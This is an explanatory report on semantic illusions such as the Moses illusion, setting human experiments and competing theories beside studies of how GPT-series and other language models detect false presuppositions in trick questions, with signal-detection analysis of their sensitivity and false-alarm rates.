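# Do language models overlook semantic anomalies the way hurried human readers do?

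## What is a semantic illusion, and what counts as missing one?

A semantic illusion occurs when a reader fails to notice a wrong word or false assumption in a text despite having the knowledge to detect it. The best-known example is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated in 1981. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", people usually answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark in the Bible belongs to Noah.

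The slip now matters in practice because people use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check text, code and answers produced by other language models. If a reviewer misses an error because it lacks some piece of knowledge, the fairly obvious remedy is to supply that knowledge. A reviewer that has the knowledge and passes the error anyway is harder to deal with, because a test of its knowledge will find nothing wrong.

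The wrong word in a semantic illusion is called the impostor, and readers miss it more often when its meaning is closer to that of the word it replaces. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) point out in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* that Moses and Noah are both old men with beards in biblical stories about water. That makes Moses a strong impostor for Noah, while Nixon, who has almost nothing in common with Noah, is a weak one. Impostor strength is a matter of degree. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) use Goliath as their weak impostor for Noah, and Goliath is at least a biblical figure. In their version of the Cinderella question, the glass slipper belongs to Snow White (strong) or Pocahontas (weak).

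Researchers have tested language models with the same kind of material. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) includes a question about the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white dog, with "dog" replaced by "cat" as the strong impostor or "mouse" as the weak one. The error can also be in a passing description. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a question about which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, so anyone who simply answers "Gaudí" has let a false presupposition pass, meaning an untrue assumption built into the question.

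This report refers repeatedly to two theories of why readers do this. The theory of good-enough processing says that readers build a rough meaning that is sufficient for their task and often leave the details unchecked. Frances (2024) reviewed two decades of experiments on the theory in *Good enough processing* and found the evidence mixed. The theory usually explains the Moses question by partial matching, in which the reader accepts the sentence because enough of it overlaps with what they remember, without comparing every part.

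The rival theory, rational inference, has readers treat an odd sentence as a slip and recover what the writer probably meant. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, state it as a rule of probability:

P(intent | sentence) ∝ P(sentence | intent) × P(intent)

A reader who sees "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed" weighs how likely it is that the writer meant one gift or several, and how likely a writer is to get the verb or the noun wrong. By the same reasoning, a question about Noah and the ark makes much more sense than one about Moses and the ark, so the reader answers the question about Noah.

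### Four reasons an error goes unreported

There are at least four possible explanations when somebody answers "two". They may not know who built the Ark. They may know, but not notice the wrong name. They may notice, take "Moses" for a slip, and answer the question the asker must have meant. Or they may notice and say nothing, out of politeness or because the experimenter seems to want a number. The answer is the same in every case, but only the person who knows who built the Ark and does not notice the wrong name has fallen for a semantic illusion.

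Ignorance is the easiest of these to test. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 200 people forty multiple-choice questions, half of them with an impostor, and afterwards asked about the facts directly ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"). Participants knew the right word in 73.2% of cases. Excluding the questions on which people lacked the knowledge reduced the illusion only from 54% to 52%, which suggests that ignorance explains little of it.

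The knowledge check comes after the trick question, which can affect the answers. In an experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had seen an impostor gave it as their answer in the knowledge check 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% of the time for people who had seen the correct version of the question and 3.3% for those who had seen a version with no name. So some people who fail the check knew the answer a few minutes earlier. Fatigue can also lower scores, as Beucler and colleagues note, and producing "Noah" from memory is harder than recognising that "Moses" is wrong. These effects tend to exclude genuine illusions along with cases of ignorance, so the measured illusion rate is probably a little too low. With a language model, the experimenter can easily avoid contamination from the trick question by asking the knowledge question in a fresh conversation.

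To find out whether people notice the error but keep quiet, researchers change the instructions. Kamas and colleagues recount 1991 experiments in which Reder and Kusbit told some participants to take each question literally and report the faulty ones, and told others to ignore small faults and answer the gist. Participants were faster and made fewer errors on the gist task. If they had been spotting the faults and choosing to overlook them, the literal task should have been easier, because the gist task adds a step. To remove the awkwardness of objecting, Speckmann and Unkelbach warned participants that some questions were impossible to answer and offered "This question can't be answered in this form" as an option every time. Participants still chose the answer that fitted Noah more than half the time.

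Those instructions should also reveal most deliberate repairs, because a reader who has consciously corrected "Moses" to "Noah" now has a reason to mention it. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, separates repaired faults from unnoticed ones more directly. His participants read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and judged at once whether they got the meaning and whether the sentence was correct. A reader who noticed the fault and repaired it should choose "Get it, but incorrect", while "Get it, correct" suggests that the reader missed the fault. The same two judgements would also separate readers who miss the error in the Moses question from those who notice it and take the question to be about Noah.

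Paape acknowledges a gap in the method, which is that a reader may unknowingly repair a sentence and then sincerely call it correct. Noticing is also a matter of degree. Beucler and colleagues found that people who gave the wrong answer to a question with an impostor were less confident than they were on sound questions, so they had apparently registered something about the error. "Did not notice" therefore has to mean something like "did not notice clearly enough to report it when asked".

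### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write, it picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Surprisal measures how unexpected a given word is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

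Suppose that after "The man who built the Ark was called", a model gives "Noah" a probability of 1/2, "Moses" 1/32 and "Nixon" 1/65,536. The surprisals are 1, 5 and 16 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so "Moses" is sixteen times less likely than "Noah" but about two thousand times more likely than "Nixon". A strong impostor like "Moses" can therefore be wrong without having a very high surprisal.

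Surprisal does not measure falsehood, because an obscure truth may have high surprisal and a popular mistake may have low surprisal. In the Moses question, the name also comes before "Ark", so the mismatch may partly raise the surprisal of "Ark" instead of "Moses". It is therefore safer to compare the total surprisal of all the words in the question with the total for the same question about Noah.

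Researchers can therefore test a model in two ways, which can give different results. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the example "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can measure the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to follow. Prompting is the harder test because the model must both have the distinction and be able to report it. In four experiments on six models, direct measurement generally gave results as good as or better than prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction.

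Those six models are very old by the standards of 2026, and the size of the gap may well have changed. Even so, a model that fails to object to "Moses" may give the word a much lower probability than "Noah", and in that case the error did make a difference inside the model. Conversely, a low probability does not show that the model could have reported the error. Outsiders often cannot compare a model's answers with its probabilities, because companies restrict access to the probabilities. Hu and Levy mention that OpenAI cut off one such source two days before a conference accepted their paper.

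Many current models also produce reasoning text, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. This text can help show why a model didn't report an error. If the steps mention that the Ark was Noah's but the final answer is still just "two", the model did not miss the error. If the steps don't mention the error, that is weaker evidence that the model missed it, because reasoning text can misrepresent what led to an answer.

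### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose that a reviewer reports 60% of the errors in a set of documents. This is its detection rate, and it means little until one also knows how often the reviewer reports a fault in a sentence that is perfectly sound, which is its false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists have long used to study perception, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

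d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer reports. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.5.

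A reviewer that flags every sentence catches every error, but its reports are worthless because they don't separate faulty sentences from sound ones. The formula for d′ is undefined when both rates are exactly 100%, but a reviewer that flags 99% of the faulty sentences and 99% of the sound ones has a d′ of zero. A reviewer that flags nothing is no better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that a model that judges every answer correct will give a perfect score whatever the true quality of the answers.

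Less extreme cases are easier to get wrong. A reviewer with 84% hits and 30% false alarms also has a d′ of about 1.5. It looks much better than the reviewer with 60% hits, but it is only readier to object, not better at telling faulty sentences from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault a reviewer requires before objecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that accept or reject recommendations, describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line. A change in accuracy may reflect a change in either one.

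Errors are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If five sentences in a hundred are wrong, the reviewer with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate will catch three of them and flag nine or ten correct ones.

This distinction affects how to read the human experiments. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, participants chose "can't say" for 39% of the questions with an impostor. In the second, a different group chose "This question can't be answered in this form" for only 32%. But the first group also rejected about 11% of the sound questions, against about 2% in the second. From these averages, d′ is roughly 1.0 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. One likely reason is that some people in the first group took "can't say" to mean "I don't know". The groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison is weak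 evidence.

Kamas and colleagues found the same pattern within a single experiment. Some students answered questions and said "can't say" to the faulty ones, while others only marked each question as distorted or normal. The students who only marked questions caught 62% of the faulty ones, compared with 40% for those who also had to answer. But they also had more false alarms (11% against 5%), and d′ hardly differed (1.62 against 1.70), so they were more suspicious but no better at telling the questions apart. Asking a related question first did seem to help. When a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" came just before the question about the Ark, d′ was 2.95, against about 2.45 after an unrelated question, with no reliable change in the readiness to object.

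The same analysis works for language models, although sensitivity and criterion are not always easy to separate. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models through 168,000 trials of telling correct facts from incorrect ones while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Temperature affected both sensitivity and criterion, so a difference in detection rate between two temperatures could come from either.

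## Why do people miss such errors, and how much does hurry matter?

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson warned their participants that some of the questions might be distorted and have no answer. The warning did not help much. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that participants still gave the illusion answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions, about two out of four per person, even though they knew enough to object. When Erickson and Mattson instead asked whether statements beginning with the critical word ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") were true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. When they replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

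Unlike the original, the true-or-false version gives participants no answer to look for and puts the wrong name first, where it gets more attention. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, reviews later experiments that changed only the emphasis. Brédart and Modolo compared "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" with "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark", and people missed the wrong name less often in the first version, which emphasizes it. Brédart and Docquier got the same result by printing the name in underlined capitals. Baker and Wagner found that readers were more likely to overlook an error, such as doctors letting blood "with the aid of rats" (it was leeches), in a passing remark than in the main clause.

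Kamas and colleagues doubted that emphasis makes people better at spotting errors. They had 27 students study the relevant facts before the test, with either the critical word in capitals ("NOAH took two animals...") or the answer in capitals ("Noah took TWO animals..."). Students who had seen NOAH fell for 24% of the distorted questions, against 33% after TWO, but they also got fewer of the sound questions right (90% against 94%). Their sensitivity hardly differed, at 0.90 after NOAH and 0.87 after TWO on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the capitals had mostly made the students readier to object, and Kamas and colleagues think emphasis had the same kind of effect in earlier studies.

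### How a wrong name gets through

People seem to miss such errors even when they don't skip the wrong word. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud before answering, and the illusion persisted. Skipping "Moses" should reduce the time spent on it, but when Reder and Kusbit later timed the reading of each word, participants who missed the error spent, if anything, slightly longer on the wrong word than those who caught it.

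Another possibility is that people read "Moses" correctly but remember the story of the Ark too vaguely to notice the conflict. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the facts beforehand. For example, they might read that Clark Kent becomes Superman in a phone booth, and later be asked what he becomes when he changes in a toll booth. Studying made people faster and more accurate in general, but it did not make them better at noticing errors like the toll booth.

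The remaining possibility is that readers miss the error when they compare the question with what they remember. In Kamas and colleagues' account of partial matching, the reader, roughly speaking, uses the terms of the question to find a stored fact that overlaps with them, then checks how well each term fits with the rest. A threshold determines how much overlap is enough. If "Moses" passes, the reader assumes the question is about the stored fact and answers "two". If the overlap is too small, the reader inspects the question more carefully. Park and Reder, whom Beucler and colleagues quote, therefore describe detection as a two-pass process in which a rough check flags a possible mismatch and a careful inspection confirms it.

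A memory that required exact matches would be close to useless. People rarely ask about a fact in the same words the listener learnt it in, and friends do not look exactly the same from one day to the next. Recognising anything therefore requires some tolerance for mismatches, and strong impostors, such as Moses, are the words that fall within that tolerance.

Reder and Cleeremans sketched how this could work in a small neural network, whose design Büttner describes. Each concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and similar concepts have overlapping patterns. The experimenters train the network on facts like "Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark" and then give it an incomplete fact to fill in. With "Moses" in place of "Noah", enough of the pattern remains for the network to produce "two". The model could also explain why more matching terms in a question strengthen the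 illusion, and why experts are less prone to it. An expert knows more about both men, so the features the two men share are a smaller part of what the expert knows. But the network only answers questions and cannot distinguish "I don't know" from "this question is faulty", so it does much more to explain why people can answer the Moses question than how anyone catches the error.

Shafto and MacKay tested which similarities make people miss a wrong name in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000), with questions such as what famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. Most people accept the question, although they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician who never went there. This Armstrong illusion was as common as the Moses illusion when the surrounding sentence was the same, and names similar in both sound and meaning fooled people more often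 still. Büttner gives the example of Andrew Johnson, the president whom Congress impeached in 1868. Samuel Johnson shares only his surname, and Theodore Roosevelt resembles him only in career, since both became president after an assassination. Lyndon Johnson shares the surname and has a similar career, so he is the most convincing substitute.

Shafto and MacKay attributed the Armstrong illusion to sound. Büttner objects that the two Armstrongs were also both famous Americans, and that in a question about the moon landing the surname "Armstrong" fits perfectly whatever first name comes before it. This objection seems right, and it suggests that how well a word fits the situation matters at least as much as how closely it resembles the word it replaces.

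Barton and Sanford tested this in 1993 with an old riddle about where to bury the survivors of an air crash. Many people start thinking about which country, without noticing that survivors are alive. Readers missed the problem more often when the accident was an air crash than when it was a bicycle accident, where one expects fewer deaths. When Barton and Sanford changed "survivors" to "surviving dead", a contradiction, detection fell from 66% to 23%. "Dead" fits a question about burial so well that most readers apparently never combined it with "surviving".

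### Does it help to try harder?

If people miss errors because they don't bother to check, paying them for correct answers should help. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students in total. Some students earned nothing for their answers. Others gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer, lost the same amount for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "don't know". The best-paid group could earn up to €12 on top of their fee.

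Without incentives, students gave the illusion answer to 8.9 of the 20 distorted questions. With a 30-cent incentive, they gave it to 7.8. The difference was statistically reliable when the two experiments were pooled, but not in the second experiment alone, and each illusion avoided cost about €4. Detection barely improved. Students correctly rejected 8.8 distorted questions without incentives and 9.1 with them, and the total number of correct answers did not reliably change. Students did answer "don't know" more often. Because wrong answers carried a fine, they had become more careful about guessing, which they could do without noticing the error in the Moses question.

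Asking people to be careful has a similar effect. Büttner reports an experiment in which van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans told one group to be both fast and accurate, and another to be accurate and ignore time. The second group caught more of the distortions but also rejected more of the sound questions. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz found that when questions were printed in a font that was hard to read, people caught more errors but gave fewer correct answers to sound questions. Song and Schwarz attribute this to people being less willing to trust their first answer, right or wrong, when the print is difficult.

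None of this clearly improves sensitivity, but the question about the sea that Moses parted did, because it drew attention to a feature that Moses and Noah do not share.

### Taking the hurry away

Many psychologists have assumed that the illusion comes from thinking too fast. On this view, which applies Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast intuition and slow deliberation, "two" is the intuitive answer, and a person has to stop and think to correct it. Some evidence supports this. Beucler and colleagues mention two studies in which people fell for the illusion more often when they had to do something else at the same time. Hannon and Daneman found that people with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at once, were better at catching distortions, especially where the rest of the sentence pointed strongly towards the expected answer.

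To find out how much deliberation adds, Beucler and colleagues asked people each question twice. In their first experiment, 100 participants each saw 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a strong impostor. Before each question, participants had two seconds to memorise the positions of four crosses in a grid. They then had five seconds to choose the first answer that came to mind, after which they stated their confidence in it and picked out the pattern of crosses. They then answered the question again, with no time limit and nothing to remember. The experimenters discarded any trial in which a participant missed the deadline or forgot the crosses, because that person might have been deliberating.

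The five-second limit constrained participants, since people who caught the error in a preliminary study without a time limit took 7.2 seconds on average. Participants correctly rejected 20.4% of the distorted questions with the limit and 35.9% with unlimited time. On the sound questions, they scored 89.1% with the limit and 92% without it, so they knew the material and weren't guessing even when rushed.

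In 62.9% of the trials with a distorted question, participants answered wrongly both at first and after thinking about it. In 16.7% they corrected a wrong first answer, in 19.2% they were right both times, and in 1.2% they changed a right answer to a wrong one. So when participants caught the problem, they did so immediately slightly more often than after further thought.

Perhaps this group could still deliberate within five seconds, so the second experiment used a four-second deadline and a harder pattern, with five dots in a larger grid. Immediate detection fell to 11.9% of trials, and correction rose to 22.5%. Participants were still wrong both times in 64.2% of trials, almost exactly as before, so the tighter limits delayed some detections without changing how often people eventually noticed the error.

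In the third experiment, 200 people answered one set of questions under the original time limits and a different set at leisure, with instructions to "think as deeply as possible". Half the participants saw strong impostors and half saw weak ones, such as Goliath in place of Noah. The table shows the share of distorted questions that people correctly rejected in each experiment.

| Experiment | Impostor | Under time pressure and memory load | Without limits |
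|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | strong | 20.4% | 35.9% |
| 2 | strong | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| 3 | strong | 13.5% | 30.1% |
| 3 | weak | 28.9% | 47.2% |

Hurry makes the illusion worse but doesn't create it. Removing the deadline and the memory task eliminated only about a fifth to a quarter of the failures in each row. People thinking as deeply as they could about questions like the one about Goliath on the Ark still failed to reject more than half of them. In the third experiment, replacing a strong impostor with a weak one helped about as much as removing the limits, and it helped whether or not people were in a hurry.

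One objection to this conclusion is that participants in the first two experiments may have stuck to their initial answers to be consistent. But people in the preliminary study, who answered only once and without limits, did no better overall (63.9% correct, against 64.9% for the final answers in the first experiment, counting sound and distorted questions together). The third experiment avoids the problem because nobody saw the same question twice.

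The other objection is that people may hurry even when nobody is rushing them. In the third experiment, people who caught an error without time pressure took only 6.3 seconds on average. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues suspected that their own participants, despite being told that time did not matter, had set themselves a deadline too short for checking how every word related to every other. This is plausible, and it means that the experiments show the effect of removing outside pressure, not what would happen if people checked every word. However, if people still hurry when they have all the time they want and instructions to think hard, that is how they normally read.

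### How much do people notice when they get it wrong?

Beucler and colleagues found that people were less confident when they answered wrongly, even under time pressure. In the first experiment, average confidence was 72.1% for wrong answers to distorted questions, against 90.3% for correct answers to sound ones. In the second, it was 70.7% against 87%. The researchers conclude that people automatically produce two competing responses, "two" and a sense that it was Noah, and that the stronger one wins. On this account, the weaker response leaves some doubt.

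This may overstate how much people notice when they never catch the error. Most of the doubt came from participants who went on to correct themselves. Those who stayed wrong showed a much smaller loss of confidence, and in the first experiment that loss was no longer statistically reliable once the experimenters excluded "don't know" answers. The evidence that people half-notice the problem is therefore fairly weak in the most common case, where they get the question wrong twice. Their confidence was also high in absolute terms, and a reader who is 70% sure of an answer will usually give it and move on.

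In the third experiment, people were about as confident in their wrong answers when the impostor was weak, like Goliath (73.4% on average), as when it was strong, like Moses (74.3%). Comparisons between individual questions sometimes showed less doubt about the harder ones, but this pattern was not reliable in the second experiment.

Researchers can look for traces of an error in electrical recordings from the scalp, without asking people about it. These recordings usually show a negative wave, called the N400, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word. *Category Mistakes Electrified* gives the example "He spread the warm bread with socks", in which "socks" produces a much larger N400 than "butter" would. The N400 is generally larger when a word is unexpected in its context, so it has something in common with surprisal.

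Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, tested the question about burying the survivors and other anomalies that are hard to detect. In English speakers, these did not produce a larger N400 but did produce a later positive wave. This fits the idea of two passes rather well. "Survivors" goes with air crashes, so the early stage that detects "socks" misses it, and the brain registers the problem only later. The later wave also shows that a normal N400 does not mean the brain treated the sentence as sound. Sanford, Bohan and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with spoken sentences, including a German version, and found that the brain's response to such anomalies varies between languages. An early check that misses "survivors" may therefore be a feature of how people process English, not of reading in general.

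### Shallow reading or sensible repair?

Partial matching is part of the wider theory of good-enough processing, which Ferreira and colleagues proposed in 2002. Frances found 531 works that cited their paper. Most mentioned the theory in passing or used it to explain a result after the fact, and only 21 tested it directly on healthy adults.

One of these studies is good evidence that people read only as deeply as their task requires. Participants read sentences in which "bank" meant the side of a river, and later said the first word that "bank" brought to mind. When the sentence mentioned the river before "bank", people were more likely to think of rivers afterwards. When it mentioned the river only after "bank", this happened consistently only if participants had to judge whether another word was related to the sentence, and not if they were just reading for comprehension. Apparently people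 don't settle the meaning of a word until they need it.

Other evidence is less favourable to the theory. People read "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated" faster than similar sentences in which it is clear who did the scratching. They seem to leave the question open when they don't need the answer. But other researchers who fitted mathematical models to the same data concluded that readers rarely did this. A Czech study tested sentences that first suggest a wrong structure and then correct it. People often answered questions as if the wrong structure were right, as the theory predicts. But they also made more mistakes unrelated to that structure, which suggests that the sentences were just difficult.

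The experiments on semantic illusions are also divided. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues found that when people had to answer a question, the impostor's similarity to the correct word affected their speed only if the impostor came early in the sentence. By the end they had the gist and could stop paying attention. When people had to judge whether a statement was true, similarity mattered in either position. So the task influences which words people read carefully. But a strict version of the claim predicts that people will catch nearly every error when their task is to find errors, they have unlimited time and they stand to gain from it, and they don't. It seems that people can choose where to look more closely, but can't simply switch to reading thoroughly.

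Gibson and colleagues developed the rival theory, rational inference, in 2013 for sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter." It predicts that readers will depart from the literal meaning more often when a small slip would explain the sentence or the writer seems error-prone, and less often when the writer tends to write strange things on purpose.

On this theory, "two" is a sensible answer in everyday life. The theory also fits the effect of impostor strength, because people who mean Noah sometimes say Moses but hardly ever say Nixon. It fits the Armstrong illusion too, because shared names are easy to confuse. So similarity, the best-established influence on the illusion, does not favour either theory.

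Errors made in experiments are harder to explain as rational inference. Half the questions in Beucler and colleagues' experiments were distorted, and the instructions warned participants that some would be impossible to answer. A reader who took this into account should quickly stop treating wrong names as innocent slips. In the study with capital letters, the computer displayed the correct response after every question, but students still fell for about three in ten distorted questions when they had studied the facts without capitals.

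The phrase "surviving dead" is a further difficulty. To repair it, a reader has to suppose that the writer meant "the dead" and accidentally added "surviving". Gibson and colleagues assume that people add words by accident less often than they leave them out, so this slip should be relatively unlikely and readers should object to the phrase. Yet far fewer readers objected to it than to "survivors" alone. This is what one would expect if readers stop checking once "dead" has filled its place in the story.

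A defender of rational inference could reply that people repair such errors automatically and unconsciously, relying on a lifetime of ordinary conversation rather than a short set of laboratory questions. That would explain why warnings and rewards do so little. But the two accounts would then mostly agree, because partial matching describes a check that tolerates small differences, and automatic inference offers a reason why it tolerates about as much as it does.

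The two theories explain one recent finding differently. In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) added a second error, such as a typo or a missing word, to sentences that already contained a semantic one. The added error distracted readers from the wrong word, and there was no clear sign that noticing it made them read more deeply. Hsu and Kaiser think that shallow reading may be the default. Rational inference predicts the same result for a different reason, since a writer who makes typos is more likely to have confused Moses with Noah as well. Putting the typos in neighbouring sentences could separate the explanations. If typos merely distract, they should do little harm there, but a reader who has decided that the writer is careless should still make allowances for the wrong word.

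## Do language models fall for the same trick questions?

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two groups of researchers tested it on questions containing errors that people often miss. It caught 74% of the errors in one group's tests and 13% in the other's.

The higher figure comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, by Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski. The models' training text may have included well-known trick questions and their answers, so the researchers paid freelancers who did not know what the study was about to write 50 new ones. One was about where whales have their gills (they have none). The researchers tested OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 on the questions, with the temperature set to zero so that the answers would vary as little as possible.

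When a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" to the question about the Sagrada Família in Madrid, the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. If it said Barcelona, they counted the first answer as an illusion. If it didn't, they grouped the first answer with nonsense and other mistakes. GPT-3-davinci-003, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT-3.5, fell for the illusion 72% of the time and caught the error 18% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74% of the errors and GPT-4 caught 88%.

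The researchers also gave 455 people one of the questions each, and 64% gave the illusion answer while 26% caught the error. The paper doesn't mention checking whether people knew the relevant facts, so some of the 64% may not have known where the church is. The true illusion rate in people was probably lower, which would make davinci-003 look worse by comparison.

When the researchers added the sentence "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions", davinci-003 caught 54% of the errors instead of 18%, and its illusion rate fell from 72% to 28%. When they instead showed it ten or more other trick questions with their solutions, it caught over 64%. Warnings help people much less. However, all 50 questions and all the examples contained an error, so the study didn't measure how often davinci-003 objects to valid questions, and the model may only have become more likely to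 object.

Zhenguang Cai and colleagues got the lower figure in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*. They tested ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, on 54 questions from Hannon and Daneman's earlier study of people. Each question had three versions, such as Snoopy the dog, Snoopy the cat and Snoopy the mouse. They told the models that one word would usually be enough, and to say "don't know" if they didn't know and "wrong" if something was wrong with the question. They included an example question about when President Ford was forced to resign, which he never was.

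ChatGPT answered "wrong" to 13% of the questions with a strong impostor and 17% of those with a weak one. Vicuna gave that answer to about 2% of each kind, which was not reliably higher than its rate for sound questions.

ChatGPT's 13% is less bad than it looks, because its false alarm rate rounds to zero. Even if the true rate was 0.5%, its sensitivity to strong impostors would be

d′ = z(0.13) − z(0.005) ≈ −1.13 + 2.58 ≈ 1.45

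That is about the same as the 1.0 and 1.5 for people in Speckmann and Unkelbach's two experiments. The estimate is rough because it comes from averages over questions of very different difficulty. But it suggests that ChatGPT could tell faulty questions from sound ones about as well as people can, and that it missed so many faulty ones because it hardly ever objected to any question.

Cai and colleagues count the gap between 13% and 17% as a humanlike result, since people also miss strong impostors more often, but the evidence is thin. To check whether ChatGPT had learnt the pattern from published papers, they removed two questions that earlier papers had used as examples, one about the pieces in chess and one about the liner that hit an iceberg. The rates became 14% and 17%, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Since the gap itself barely changed, this means that the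 original result was borderline, not that the published examples had produced it. The researchers ran each question a thousand times, which gives a precise figure for those 54 questions, but we can't infer much from them about other questions. Beucler and colleagues found a much larger effect in people.

### Why did one study find 74% and the other 13%?

The warning can't explain the difference. Cai and colleagues told ChatGPT that some questions would be faulty, while Hagendorff and colleagues gave no warning in their main test. The warning should have helped ChatGPT, yet Cai and colleagues reported the lower figure. The knowledge check can't explain the difference either, because both percentages are shares of all the faulty questions, including any where the model lacked the relevant fact.

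A more likely cause is the range of answers each test allowed. In Hagendorff and colleagues' test, a model could both correct the question and answer it. GPT-4 replied that the Sagrada Família is in Barcelona and that Gaudí designed it. In Cai and colleagues' test, ChatGPT had to choose between "Peanuts" and "wrong". OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be helpful, which may well have made it more likely to give the answer.

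The scoring may have made this worse. Cai and colleagues counted "wrong" as a detection and any other answer as a miss, so a reply such as "Snoopy is a dog" would be a miss. The paper doesn't report how often ChatGPT replied like this, but the researchers published their data, so anyone could count.

The two papers can't settle the other possibilities:

- **The conversation.** ChatGPT answered about three dozen questions in each session. A long run of one-word answers makes another one more likely. Vicuna saw only one question per session and did even worse, but it was a much weaker model.
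- **The questions.** Hannon and Daneman's questions may have been harder for a model. They were apparently not harder for people, who caught far more of them than ChatGPT did, whereas people caught only 26% of the errors in Hagendorff and colleagues' questions. But Hannon and Daneman had warned their participants, so the human results are not comparable.
- **The version.** Cai and colleagues used the ChatGPT of 9 January 2023 for this test. Their twelve experiments went through four versions in about two months, and OpenAI published little about what changed between them.

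To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same model both sets of questions under both sets of instructions. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) does something similar with false statements, which it puts both in requests to verify them and in ordinary requests for information. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) repeated Cai and colleagues' task with 20 models and about 1,900 people, asking each question in a new conversation. But it scored the models only on how closely the distribution of their answers matched that of people, so a low score could mean that a model catches far more errors than people do or far fewer.

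Later work shows that wording alone can change results a great deal. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on the same questions in several wordings. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the typical model got 18.5% of questions right in every wording and 76.6% right in at least one. For school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.8% and 97.8%. Trick questions seem to be especially sensitive to phrasing, so a detection rate from one set of instructions is weak evidence about a model.

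Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that ChatGPT may also have repaired some of the faulty questions. They gave it sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter received something. ChatGPT answered as if the daughter got the candle 92% of the time. For "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", it did so only 56% of the time. Rational inference predicts this difference, because a writer is more likely to leave out "to" than to add it by accident. People showed the same pattern, but across both kinds of sentence they departed from the literal meaning 45% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT repairs sentences this readily, it might do the same with Snoopy the cat. However, it could only answer yes or no, so the experiment can't show whether it detected anything odd.

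### Why did the illusion first grow and then shrink?

The smallest models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study seldom fell for the illusion, because they could hardly answer the questions. GPT-3-babbage, a smaller version of GPT-3, gave nonsensical or ignorant answers 52% of the time. Davinci-003 did so only 10% of the time, and illusions accounted for most of the difference. This makes sense, since a model can be fooled by the Moses question only if it has learnt to associate animals, the Ark and "two". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, also mentions that early or smaller models often answered "Two" to the Moses question.

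The fall came suddenly with ChatGPT, and size probably had little to do with it. ChatGPT-3.5 was a version of davinci-003 that OpenAI had trained further for conversation, so the two were probably about the same size. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the extra training may explain the fall. OpenAI's human trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations, and other people ranked the model's answers. The people ranking answers may have preferred ones that corrected a mistake, but OpenAI had not published enough to confirm this.

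Another possibility is that OpenAI included similar puzzles in the training. Hagendorff and colleagues think this is more likely for the mathematical puzzles in their study, which all follow a few templates. In one, two objects cost a certain amount together and one costs a certain amount more than the other, so a model can learn the trick from a few examples. The semantic illusions have no common template, so seeing a question about whales' gills gives little help with one about a church in Spain.

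If further training did reduce the illusion, it may have done so largely by making models more likely to object. Davinci-003 already had the knowledge to expose most of the errors, and a one-sentence warning tripled the number it caught. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether a model should always object, since people often let small mistakes pass to keep a conversation flowing.

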